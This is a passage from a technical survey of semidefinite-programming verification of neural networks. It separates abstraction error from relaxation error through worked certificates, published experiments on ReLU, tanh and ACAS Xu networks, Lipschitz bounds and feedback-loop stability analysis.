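$$(z-y)^\top M\, y \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $M$ has no positive entries off its diagonal and no negative row or column sums. This has no linear terms, so it cannot express $y \ge 0$. It also holds when $y = z$, so the description admits a network in which every neuron passes its input through unchanged.

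A single neuron is enough to make the test fail. Let $f(x) = \max(0,x)$, $\bar x = -2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The neuron is off throughout the interval from $-3$ to $-1$, so $L = 0$. For one neuron, the O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraint is just $y(x-y) \ge 0$, and the best certificate is

$$9 - y^2 = 2\,y(x-y) + 3\bigl(1 - (x+2)^2\bigr) + 2(x+3)^2 + (x-y)^2.$$

It proves only that $L \le 3$. The optimal lifted matrix is unique and has rank one, and it encodes the point $(-3,-3)$. The relaxation error is therefore zero, and the bound is too high by 3 because of abstraction error. Running the neuron at $x=-3$ gives 0 instead of $-3$, which shows that the abstraction allows a point the neuron cannot produce.

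The new multipliers may still make the test succeed more often. Ebihara and colleagues prove that their set of multipliers contains both older sets, so its bound is never worse, and it can be exact when the older sets' bounds are not. In their two examples, they solve only the program with the new multipliers, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

### When the rank is above one

A solution of higher rank can occur even when both errors are zero. Take a network with two neurons, $y_1 = \max(0,x)$ and $y_2 = \max(0,-x)$, whose output $y_1 + y_2$ is $|x|$. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the true maximum is 1, and the certified bound is also 1:

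$$\begin{aligned} 1 - y_1 - y_2 = {}& y_1(x - y_1) + y_2(-x-y_2) + \tfrac12(1-x^2) \\ & + \left(y_1 - \tfrac x2 - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(y_2 + \tfrac x2 - \tfrac12\right)^2. \end{aligned}$$

The inputs $1$ and $-1$ each give an optimal rank-one matrix, and every mixture of the two matrices is also optimal. Zhang points out that interior-point methods converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, so they return a rank-one matrix only if it is the unique solution. In this example, by symmetry, such a solver approaches the equal mixture. The average input of that mixture is $G[x] = 0$, where the network outputs 0, so running the network on the average input does not show that the bound is exact.

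The average input can still be useful as an attack. In one experiment on a network with 50 neurons in one layer, Zhang found a range of settings in which the relaxation was loose. In that range, the recovered inputs missed his output target but still made the network misclassify them.

We can try to prove exactness from a higher-rank solution by splitting it into points that are all real network evaluations. In the example, every such point must satisfy $y_1 = (x+1)/2$ and $y_2 = (1-x)/2$, because the last two squares must be zero. If we also require $y_1$ and $y_2$ to be nonnegative at each of these points, $x$ must lie between $-1$ and $1$. The average of $x^2$ is 1, so each point has $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, and running the network on either input attains the bound.

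The same method works for any feedforward ReLU network if the lifted program has the constraints of the completely positive program. A factorization into nonnegative vectors then proves that the bound is exact, because each vector gives an evaluation of the network and the average output of these evaluations equals the bound. Finding such a factorization is hard in general, but not for a doubly nonnegative matrix of rank two. We can write that matrix as $YY^\top$, where each row of $Y$ is a vector in the plane. The inner products of these vectors are the entries of the matrix, which are nonnegative, so no two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. They therefore all fit in a quarter of the plane, which we can rotate onto the nonnegative quadrant to make every entry of $Y$ nonnegative.

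The multipliers can prove the opposite, that a relaxation error is present. At any described point, a certificate writes $d - g(w)$ as a sum of terms that are each zero or positive, so the point can attain the bound $d$ only if every term is zero there. Consider the certificate of $\tfrac78$ for the earlier neuron, with $x$ between $-1$ and $3$ and objective $y - \tfrac34x$. The box term $\tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)$ is zero only at $x=-1$ and $x=3$. At these values of $x$, the leftover square $\tfrac12\left(y - \tfrac{x}{2} - 1\right)^2$ is zero only if $y = \tfrac12$ and $y = \tfrac52$, respectively. Neither point satisfies the ReLU equality, so no described point reaches $\tfrac78$ and the relaxation error is positive. We don't need to know $v_Q$ or $v^*$ for this proof, but with a numerical solver we would have to decide which terms count as zero.

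### Proving that the solver has finished

Some methods also produce a certificate that the semidefinite program was solved to optimality. This proves that the reported number is $v_S$, but $v_S$ may still be above $v^*$. For the neuron above, a lifted matrix and multipliers that both give $\tfrac78$ show that the program's optimal value is $\tfrac78$, but the true maximum is $\tfrac34$.

Low-rank methods need such a certificate because they replace the convex program with a nonconvex one. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, write the lifted matrix of the 2018 program as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns. Let $v(r)$ be the largest value with this restriction. With one column, the problem is the original verification problem, and each extra column allows more mixtures:

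$$v^* = v(1) \le v(2) \le \cdots \le v_S.$$

A local solver may stop at a value below $v(r)$, so Chiu and Zhang take the bound from the solver's multipliers. All the restricted problems have the same dual, the ordinary multiplier program. Any multipliers with the right signs therefore give a valid bound once the bound is corrected for negative eigenvalues in the slack matrix.

If the corrected bound matches the value of $UU^\top$, both equal $v_S$. Chiu and Zhang prove that the solver's multipliers give this match at a global optimum, provided that $U$ has enough columns and the neurons' inputs satisfy a nonzero condition. If the leftover matrix has a negative eigenvalue instead, its eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution after a column is added to $U$. In their experience, at most 10 columns reduced the difference between the two values to $10^{-8}$, although the number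 needed for a guarantee can grow as the square root of the number of neurons.

Zhang's earlier method uses two columns. If the second column is zero for all the inputs, it is also zero for every neuron, so the solution has rank one and is a real network evaluation. A known result about low-rank methods shows that a local optimum of this kind is also globally optimal for the semidefinite program, so the relaxation is exact.

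Zhang and colleagues, who solve the doubly nonnegative relaxation with two columns, distinguish a certified solution from a certified bound. Their program has so many active nonnegativity constraints that the multipliers are not unique, and the ones the solver returns may fail to certify an optimal solution. They therefore search all the multipliers consistent with the solution for those that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the leftover matrix. If that eigenvalue is nonnegative, the solution is optimal. If it is negative and a regularity condition holds, the solution is not optimal.

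For this two-column method, proving that a solution is optimal also proves that the relaxation is exact. The solution is a doubly nonnegative matrix of rank two, so by the rotation argument it is a mixture of real network evaluations, and its value cannot exceed $v^*$. If the certificate shows that this value is also the optimum of the relaxation, then that optimum equals $v^*$. So when the relaxation is loose, no two-column solution can be certified as optimal.

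The argument fails with three columns. Replacing each $0.6$ in the earlier pentagon matrix with $(\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$ gives a doubly nonnegative matrix of rank three. It is still not completely positive, because its neighbor entries add up to about $3.09$, and in a completely positive matrix with this pattern they add up to at most $2.5$. If the method is extended to add columns when certification fails, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, a certified solution will no longer prove that the bound is exact.

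## How large is each error in published experiments?

ReLU networks can be described exactly, which leaves no abstraction error, so published experiments on them measure the relaxation error or at least give a lower bound on it. The relaxation error ranges from zero on most small random networks to at least 49 percent of the certified interval on networks trained for aircraft collision avoidance. Experiments on tanh networks compare only certified bounds, so the sizes of the two errors remain unknown.

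### Random networks with a known worst case

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) reports early measurements on random ReLU networks, with 100 networks for each depth from one to five hidden layers. Each network had ten inputs, one output, and normally distributed weights and biases. Each input could vary by up to 0.2 from 1. A mixed-integer solver found the true worst case for networks with one or two hidden layers. The table shows the average values and the relaxation errors calculated from them.

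| Hidden layers | True worst case | DeepSDP bound | 2018 program's bound | Relaxation error of DeepSDP | Relaxation error of the 2018 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | unknown | at least 1.13 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | unknown | at least 6.41 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | unknown | at least 47.5 |

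DeepSDP's relaxation error rose from 5 percent of the true worst case with one hidden layer to 24 percent with two. Because the true worst case also nearly doubled, the error itself grew about tenfold. However, adding a constant to the network's output would change these percentages without changing the error.

From three layers on, both certified bounds grew more than fourfold with each extra layer. The relaxation error may have grown more slowly, because the outputs of these random networks may also grow with depth. A gradient attack on the same networks would have given upper bounds on the relaxation error with little computation.

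The linear program in the same comparison gave average bounds of 1.81 and 7.62 for one and two layers, so its total gaps were 0.74 and 5.58. If the solver reached the optimum, these gaps are entirely abstraction error. In that case, the error from the linear description at two layers was more than eleven times the error DeepSDP introduced by combining exact constraints with multipliers.

Fazlyab and colleagues also found that removing the couplings between neurons within each layer did not loosen the bounds, but that couplings between layers were very effective at tightening them. This fits the table, where the DeepSDP and 2018 bounds are almost equal for a network with one hidden layer, which has only couplings within that layer.

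### Removing constraints from the doubly nonnegative relaxation

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* reports experiments on 100 smaller networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons, and one output. Brown and colleagues drew the weights and biases uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. They minimized the output over inputs between $-1$ and $0.1$ and compared each relaxation's result with the exact minimum from mixed-integer programming.

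The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact. DeepSDP and a version of the 2018 program with triangle cuts were sometimes exact, and the original 2018 program never was. The median gaps of these three earlier programs were orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. All four programs describe ReLU exactly, so these differences come from relaxation error.

Brown and colleagues then removed constraints from the doubly nonnegative relaxation one group at a time. The relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000 without the requirement that every matrix entry be nonnegative, and from 63 to 40,000 without the squared layer equations. Both groups are redundant, so these errors are entirely relaxation error.

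However, the exact figures mean little, because each of these two reduced programs has no finite bound for almost any of the networks. Take one neuron, and suppose first that matrix entries may be negative. For any $t > 0$, consider an equal mixture of the ReLU pairs

$$(x, y) = (t, t) \quad \text{and} \quad (x, y) = (-t, 0).$$

The reduced program restricts only the average of the inputs $t$ and $-t$, so the inputs themselves can lie far outside the limits. Their average is zero, which is within the limits, but the average output is $t/2$, which can be as large as we like.

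Removing the squared layer equations causes a similar problem. For a neuron whose input is zero, let $p$ and $n$ be the positive and negative parts, and mix

$$(p, n) = (2t, 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (p, n) = (0, 2t)$$

equally. The difference $p - n$ averages zero, as the unsquared equation requires, and $pn$ is zero at both points. Yet the neuron's average output is $t$.

If some neuron has a negative output weight, either construction can decrease the network's output without limit when the program minimizes it. With ten random weights, the chance that none is negative is 1 in 1,024. The reported errors therefore reflect where the solver stopped. It can easily stop at a finite value because the output changes in proportion to $t$, while some matrix entries grow like $t^2$.

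This also explains why the earlier programs did much better than the reduced ones, even though both omit some of the same constraints. The earlier programs describe the input range with products such as $(x-l)(u-x) \ge 0$, which limit how far apart the inputs in a mixture can be. Brown and colleagues likewise attribute much of those programs' accuracy to the extra constraints they include.

Removing the unsquared input equations had the smallest effect, and the relaxation sometimes stayed exact. The removal does not change the described set here, although such a removal can. The upper limit on an input becomes $(x+s)^2 = 0.1^2$ with $s \ge 0$, so $x$ is either $0.1 - s$ or $-0.1 - s$, both of which are at most $0.1$. The lower limit works the same way. Any increase in the bound is therefore relaxation error here too.

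### How often the doubly nonnegative relaxation is exact

Zhang and colleagues extended these tests in 2026 to networks of different widths and depths. They kept the two inputs, the input range and the uniform random weights, and generated 100 networks for each architecture. They varied width in networks with a single hidden layer, and depth in networks with four neurons per hidden layer. The doubly nonnegative relaxation matched the mixed-integer answer in all but two instances, while the 2018 program became looser as the networks grew.

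Both programs start from an exact description, so the difference between their results comes from relaxation error. In these networks, nearly all of the 2018 program's relaxation error comes from lacking the constraints that the doubly nonnegative relaxation adds.

This result is separate from the success rate of the paper's two-column solver, which was 84 to 100 percent depending on the architecture, and 95 percent on the networks with ten hidden neurons. When the solver failed, it was usually because it had reached a local optimum, not because the relaxation was loose.

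No known theorem predicts that the relaxation would be exact this often. The order-2 theorem of Azuma and colleagues is about a different relaxation and does not cover fully connected layers with two or more undecided neurons. The evidence is therefore only experimental, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the relaxation is exact as often for larger, trained networks.

### Trained networks for collision avoidance

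ACAS Xu is a set of networks trained to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Khalife and colleagues certified an upper and a lower bound on the output $y_1$ with three programs, and reported the width of the resulting interval.

| Constraints | Width of the interval for $y_1$ | Solver time per bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU constraints | 182.2 | 8.3 seconds |
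| The same, with coupling within blocks of neurons | 128.2 | 239 seconds |
| The same, with coupling and tighter neuron bounds | 93.1 | 258 seconds |

To interpret these widths, we have to check that the added constraints are redundant. For a block of neurons with inputs $z$ and outputs $y$, the coupling constraint has the form

$$2\sum_i q_i\, y_i(z_i - y_i) + r^\top (P + N)\, r \ \ge\ 0, \qquad r = \begin{bmatrix} y - z \\ y \end{bmatrix},$$

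where $P$ is positive semidefinite and $N$ has no negative entries. The exact ReLU constraints make every term in the sum zero. They also make every entry of $r$ nonnegative, so $r^\top N r$ is a sum of nonnegative products. The remaining term, $r^\top P r$, is never negative. The coupling constraint therefore follows from constraints that the program already contains.

The tighter neuron bounds are redundant for a different reason. Every true network evaluation satisfies them, so they remove no points from an exact description. Khalife and colleagues calculate the bounds layer by layer, using semidefinite programs to enclose a layer's outputs in a polytope and then linear programs to bound the next layer's inputs over that polytope. They also use the bounds to identify neurons that are always on or always off and replace those neurons with linear functions, which removes no points from an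 exact description either.

All three programs therefore have the same described worst case at each end of the interval. The reduction in width from 182.2 to 93.1 is entirely a reduction in relaxation error, and the first program's relaxation error, added over the two ends, is at least

$$182.2 - 93.1 = 89.1,$$

or 49 percent of its width. By the same reasoning, the program with coupling but without tighter bounds has a relaxation error of at least $35.1$, or 27 percent of its width.

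These are only lower bounds. The last interval may contain more relaxation error, which we could measure by finding the true range of $y_1$ with a complete verifier.

Even with this error, Khalife and colleagues proved three standard safety properties for every ACAS Xu network to which they apply. Two of the properties require that $y_1$ not be the smallest of the five outputs. To prove this, it is enough to find nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$, not all zero, for which

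$$\sum_{i=1}^4 \lambda_i\,(y_{i+1} - y_1) \ \le\ 0$$

throughout the input set, because at least one other output must then be no larger than $y_1$. When the program could not prove this for the whole input set, they split the set and tried again on each piece.

### Tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues solved the same semidefinite program with two descriptions of tanh. The generic description consists of the sector $y(z-y) \ge 0$ and the bound $1-y^2 \ge 0$. The verified one is their sample-based description, which has nine constraints per neuron.

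The experiments covered 27 configurations with 10, 20 or 40 inputs, two, four or six hidden layers, and 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. The results for each configuration are averages over 100 random networks with two outputs, with every input ranging from $-1$ to $1$. The generic description gave output intervals that were 38.7 to 94.8 percent wider. The table shows eight of the configurations, along with results from the linear bounding method $\alpha$-CROWN.

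| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Generic width compared with verified | $\alpha$-CROWN width compared with verified | Time, generic | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4% | −1.5% | 0.36 s | 0.59 s |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7% | −24.5% | 0.65 s | 3.66 s |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7% | +2.0% | 1.28 s | 10.82 s |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7% | +10.1% | 14.6 s | 300.8 s |
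| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7% | +2.6% | 0.43 s | 1.65 s |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3% | −13.8% | 0.84 s | 6.29 s |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0% | +18.7% | 2.55 s | 17.67 s |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4% | +24.8% | 17.6 s | 378.0 s |

The extra width of the generic intervals is not simply abstraction error, because changing the description can change both errors. For either end of the interval, written as a maximization, the difference between the bounds is

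$$v_S^{\rm gen} - v_S^{\rm ver} = \underbrace{\left(v_Q^{\rm gen} - v_Q^{\rm ver}\right)}_{\text{change in abstraction error}} + \underbrace{\left[\left(v_S^{\rm gen} - v_Q^{\rm gen}\right) - \left(v_S^{\rm ver} - v_Q^{\rm ver}\right)\right]}_{\text{change in relaxation error}}.$$

The experiment measures only the left side. For example, certified bounds of 1.7 and 1.0 differ by 0.7. Most of that difference comes from abstraction error if the described worst cases are 1.5 and 0.9, but from relaxation error if they are 1.0 and 0.9.

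Neither description contains the other. At $z = 0$, the sector allows only $y = 0$, while the verified constraints allow a small range of outputs because Khalife and colleagues proved them on a thin strip around the curve. Without solving for $v_Q$, we cannot be certain that the verified description has the lower described worst case for every network. Using the sector together with the verified constraints would guarantee this, but would add a tenth multiplier per neuron.

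To separate the two changes, we would need to compute $v_Q$ for both descriptions, using a mixed-integer solver for the generic one and a global quadratic solver for the verified one. For the smallest networks in the experiment, the mixed-integer program would need only 32 binary variables. We could compare the two descriptions without knowing the true worst case, since it cancels out, but we would need it to find how much abstraction error remains.

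We can also run a test that takes less computation and might be conclusive. We search for a point that satisfies the generic description and has an objective value $L$ above $v_S^{\rm ver}$. Since $v_S^{\rm ver}$ is at least as large as both $v^*$ and $v_Q^{\rm ver}$, such a point proves that the generic description has an abstraction error of at least $L - v_S^{\rm ver}$, and that the verified description removes at least that much. If the search finds no such point, we learn nothing about the split.

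The $\alpha$-CROWN results give a lower bound on the total gap for some networks. For networks with ten inputs and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, its intervals were on average 24.5 percent narrower than the verified ones. The true output range lies inside both, so the two errors together make up, on average, at least 24.5 percent of the verified interval and at least about 61 percent of the generic one. In wider networks, $\alpha$-CROWN's intervals were usually wider than the verified ones, so they provide no such lower bound for the verified description.

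### Network size, trained weights and cost

The most complete measurements come from the smallest networks. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was almost always exact in tests with only two inputs, and the deeper networks in those tests had only four neurons per layer. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons, we have only a lower bound on the relaxation error. For the largest tanh networks, which have 384, we have no separate figure for either error.

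Most of the networks also have random weights, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to trained ones. Training changes which neurons can switch within the input set and how strongly the neurons depend on one another, and both can affect the relaxation error. The ACAS Xu result shows that this error can be large in trained networks, but we can't tell from it whether training made the error larger or smaller. Comparing trained and random networks with the same architecture, input set and semidefinite program could show which.

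Trained networks can also make $v_S$ itself hard to compute. Ueda and colleagues examined benchmark networks with two to nine layers of 100 neurons, including some trained in the standard way and some trained to resist attacks. With every training method, the lifted programs had lost strict feasibility or were close to losing it. They conclude that the semidefinite relaxation causes the problem, rather than any particular training method.

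Computing time limits how far we can reduce either error. On the ACAS Xu networks, coupling neurons within blocks made the interval 30 percent narrower but took 29 times as long per bound. Using the tighter neuron bounds as well added only 19 seconds per bound, but finding them requires solving at least two more semidefinite programs for each neuron in the layers that use them. For tanh networks with ten inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the verified description made the intervals about 47 percent narrower but took 21 times as long.

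Low-rank methods may eventually reduce the computation required. The running time of Zhang and colleagues' two-column method grew much more slowly with network size than that of an interior-point solver. However, the comparison used networks with every weight equal to 1 and a single allowed input, so it measured speed and not accuracy. To prove that a solution is optimal, they still have to solve a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original one. They suggest stopping the solver as soon as it finds valid multipliers, but leave a faster version to future work.

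## How do the errors divide in Lipschitz bounds and in feedback loops?

Quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU network exactly when the goal is to bound how large its output can get. Certificates of the same kind are also used to bound how fast the output can change as the input changes, and to check whether a system containing the network settles down over time. In both of these cases, the usual constraints leave an abstraction error even for ReLU.

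### Constraints on differences

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number $L^*$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L^*\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, for all inputs. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) bounds it from above with a semidefinite program called LipSDP.

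LipSDP compares two runs of the network. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the two inputs, and let $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta y_i$ be the resulting differences in the input and output of neuron $i$. If the slope of the activation function always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU and tanh, then

$$\Delta y_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta y_i) \ge 0.$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, meaning one on differences instead of values. LipSDP finds the smallest $L$ for which some multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ give

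$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta y_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta y_i) + s,$$

where $s$ is a quadratic that is never negative. Call this smallest value $L_S$.

The described Lipschitz constant, $L_Q$, has a simple formula. The incremental constraint holds exactly when $\Delta y_i = d_i\,\Delta z_i$ for some slope $d_i$ between 0 and 1. Put the slopes of each layer in a diagonal matrix $D_k$, and the network becomes a product of matrices:

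$$L_Q = \max_{D_1,\dots,D_\ell} \bigl\| W^\ell D_\ell W^{\ell-1} \cdots D_1 W^0 \bigr\|.$$

The norm is convex in each slope, so it reaches its maximum with every slope at 0 or 1, which for ReLU means every neuron is off or on. The true constant $L^*$ is the maximum of this norm over the on-off patterns that occur on some region of inputs, whereas $L_Q$ is the maximum over all $2^n$ patterns of the $n$ neurons. The abstraction error $L_Q - L^*$ therefore comes from patterns that the network never reaches.

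### Two neurons that are never on together

Consider the network

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x).$$

The network computes $f(x) = x$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the slopes are treated as independent, $\Delta f = (d_1 + d_2)\,\Delta x$ and $L_Q = 2$, which is reached when both neurons are on, although no input turns both on.

LipSDP also gives 2, because

$$\begin{aligned} 4\,\Delta x^2 - (\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 = {}& 4\,\Delta y_1(\Delta x - \Delta y_1) + 4\,\Delta y_2(-\Delta x - \Delta y_2) \\ & + (2\Delta x - \Delta y_1 + \Delta y_2)^2 + 2(\Delta y_1 + \Delta y_2)^2. \end{aligned}$$

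The abstraction error is 1 and the relaxation error is zero.

The missing information is in the biases, which cancel when we subtract one run from the other. The network $\max(0, x+1) - \max(0, 1-x)$ has the same weights, but both of its neurons are on for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, where its slope is 2. LipSDP solves the same program for both networks, so its bound must hold for both. Suitable biases can produce any on-off pattern near a chosen input. For ReLU networks, $L_Q$ is therefore the largest true Lipschitz constant of any network with the given weights.

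To remove this abstraction error, we can keep the values from both runs as variables and impose the exact ReLU constraints on each run. For the first network, let $e = y_1 - y_2 - x$. Then

$$-e^2 = y_1y_2 + (y_1 - x)(y_2 + x) - y_1(y_1 - x) - y_2(y_2 + x).$$

The first two products on the right are nonnegative for ReLU and the last two are zero. If the program includes these products, it can prove that $e = 0$ in both runs and then certify every $L$ above 1, but the lifted matrix has about four times as many entries. The local Lipschitz bound of Ebihara and colleagues fixes one of the two runs, so it keeps the neurons' values without a second copy.

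Finding $L^*$ takes exponential time in general. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists mixed-integer programming and branch and bound among the exact methods. For a small network, we can find $L_Q$ by trying all the patterns and so measure the two errors separately.

### What more incremental constraints can do

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also characterize every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies. The complete set is much larger than LipSDP's list, and testing whether a matrix belongs to it takes $4^n$ copositivity conditions. However, if one run puts a neuron's input below zero and the other puts it above, the neuron can produce any slope between 0 and 1, independently of the other neurons. So every point that satisfies the slope constraints is a possible pair of differences for the layer, and it also satisfies all the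 other valid incremental constraints. Those other constraints are therefore redundant, and adding them can reduce only relaxation error.

Their example shows such a reduction. The network has three inputs, two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second. Leaving out the biases, the neurons' inputs are

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= -0.575\,x_1 + 0.42\,x_2 + 0.05\,x_3, \\ z_2 &= -0.73\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 - 1.02\,x_3, \\ z_3 &= 1.12\,y_1 - 0.63\,y_2, \end{aligned}$$

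and the network's two outputs are $-0.7\,y_3$ and $-1.3\,y_3$.

The slope constraints gave a bound of 1.2528 and the complete set gave 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among 10 million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817.

Trying all the patterns gives $L_Q = 1.1817$, which occurs with every neuron on. Some inputs turn every neuron on whatever the biases are, because the two rows of $W^0$ are linearly independent. So $L^* = L_Q$, and LipSDP's excess of 0.0711 is entirely relaxation error. Vahedi Noori and colleagues initially conjectured that the slope constraints included every valid incremental constraint, but examples like this one refuted the conjecture. The smaller bound took 3.6 seconds to compute instead of 0.3.

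The error comes from the two slopes in the first layer, $d_1$ and $d_2$. Let $a$ be $1.12$ times the first row of $W^0$ and $b$ be $-0.63$ times the second, so that the program maximizes $\|d_1a + d_2b\|$. The vectors $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ all have length about 0.80. Lifting allows a mixture in which each slope averages $\tfrac34$ and their product averages $\tfrac38$. Real slopes between 0 and 1 satisfy $(1-d_1)(1-d_2) \ge 0$, so with those averages their product would have to average at least $\tfrac12$. The impossible mixture raises the squared bound by a factor of about $\tfrac98$, which accounts for the whole excess.

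For one hidden layer and a single output, this kind of error has a limit. LipSDP is then equivalent to a standard relaxation for maximizing a convex quadratic over on-off choices, and a theorem that Nesterov proved in 1998 implies that

$$L_S \le \sqrt{\pi/2}\; L_Q \approx 1.25\, L_Q.$$

Wang, Prakriya and Jha connected Lipschitz estimation to approximation constants of this kind in 2022.

Abstraction error has no such limit. The earlier network with two identical neurons and output $y_1 - y_2$ has a true Lipschitz constant of 0, but the abstraction allows the neurons to have slopes of 1 and 0, which gives $L_Q = 1$.

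### An invalid constraint

It is tempting to remove this last error by coupling the two neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues included the following constraint in the most accurate version of LipSDP:

$$(\Delta y_i - \Delta y_j)\bigl[(\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j) - (\Delta y_i - \Delta y_j)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

It resembles the coupling constraint in DeepSDP, which is valid because it compares two neurons in the same run, and the points for both neurons lie on the same activation curve. The differences between two runs need not lie on a common curve, because $d_i$ and $d_j$ can be different slopes.

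Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed by counterexample that the constraint is false, in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Take two ReLU neurons whose inputs are $(0, 1)$ in one run and $(-1.5, 0)$ in the other. Then $\Delta z = (1.5, 1)$ and $\Delta y = (0, 1)$, so the left side is $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$.

They also constructed a network for which the resulting "bound" is wrong:

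$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - \tfrac12.$$

This function stays within 0.0843 of $\cos x$ for $x$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. In their version, both neurons have the input weight $-1$, so $\Delta z_1 = \Delta z_2$. The coupling constraint then becomes $-(\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 \ge 0$, which implies that the output never changes. The identity

$$L^2\,\Delta x^2 - \Delta f^2 = -(\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 + L^2\,\Delta x^2$$

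"certifies" every positive $L$, however small.

Here the described constant is 0, which is less than the true one. The S-procedure is exact in this case, so the relaxation error is zero. The inequality $v^* \le v_Q$ assumes that every true network evaluation satisfies the description, and that assumption fails here. With an invalid constraint, $v_Q - v^*$ can be negative, and the certificate is no longer a proof.

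A bound that is too low can also look accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the couplings gave values almost equal to a simple lower bound. Because the couplings are invalid, that agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Sampling pairs of inputs can expose an invalid bound, but only if the ratio of output change to input change exceeds the bound for some sampled pair.

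LipSDP is valid without the couplings between neurons. Pauli and colleagues use this version for training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also gives each neuron a separate multiplier and notes that this differs from the original theorem.

A valid but loose constraint can only make the bound too high. For example, Fazlyab and colleagues give 0 and 1 as slope limits for the sigmoid, while Pauli and colleagues use the tighter upper limit of $\tfrac14$. Using 1 instead of $\tfrac14$ multiplies both $L_Q$ and $L_S$ by 4 for every hidden layer.

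### A third loss in feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the network's output influences its own later input. Recurrent networks have this form, as do machines with a neural network as their controller. A simple model is

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bw(k), \qquad z(k) = Cx(k) + Dw(k), \qquad w(k) = \phi(z(k)),$$

where $x(k)$ is now the state of the system at time step $k$, and $z$ and $w$ are the inputs and outputs of the neurons. The loop is stable if the state stays near zero whenever it starts near zero, and returns to zero from every starting point.

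To prove stability, we look for a Lyapunov function: a function $V$ of the state that is positive everywhere except at zero and decreases at every step. Most programs consider only quadratic functions, $V(x) = x^\top P x$. They search for $P$ and the multipliers together, so that

$$V(x) - V(Ax + Bw) = \text{a weighted sum of constraints on } (z, w) + s,$$

with $s$ positive except at zero. This is again a semidefinite program.

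Restricting $V$ to quadratic functions adds a third loss. Suppose we multiply the feedback by a number $\alpha$ and ask how large $\alpha$ can be before we lose stability. Let $\alpha^*$ be the true limit and $\alpha_S$ the limit we can certify. Between them are $\alpha_Q$, the limit for every behavior that satisfies the constraints, and $\alpha_V$, the limit up to which some quadratic function decreases along all those behaviors. Then

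$$\alpha^* - \alpha_S = \underbrace{(\alpha^* - \alpha_Q)}_{\text{abstraction error}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_Q - \alpha_V)}_{\text{Lyapunov-class error}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_V - \alpha_S)}_{\text{relaxation error}}.$$

The order is the reverse of the earlier one because a larger margin is better.

A similar restriction appears in Lipschitz bounds computed layer by layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) starts from a recursion that passes a function from each layer to the next and would in theory give the exact constant. To make the recursion tractable, the method allows only quadratic functions. For fully connected networks, the resulting constraints are equivalent to those of LipSDP, so the restriction adds no error beyond what LipSDP already has.

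### Finding a destabilizing activation function

If no stability certificate exists, the solution of the dual program can sometimes show that the description is the cause. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2024) studies continuous-time loops, $\dot x = Ax + Bw$, with O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers for the class of activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1. When the program has no solution, its dual has a solution $H$, which is a positive semidefinite matrix.

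Suppose $H$ has rank one, with $H = (h, w)(h, w)^\top$, and let $z = Ch + Dw$. The dual constraints then imply that $Ah + Bw = 0$ and that

$$w_i(z_i - w_i) \ge 0, \qquad (w_i - w_j)\bigl[(z_i - z_j) - (w_i - w_j)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

The second line means that the points $(z_i, w_i)$ and the origin all lie on one curve with slopes between 0 and 1. Joining them with straight lines gives an activation function in the assumed class. With that function in the loop, a state that starts at $h$ stays there, and Gyotoku and colleagues prove that $h$ is not zero. The loop is therefore unstable for at least one function in the class.

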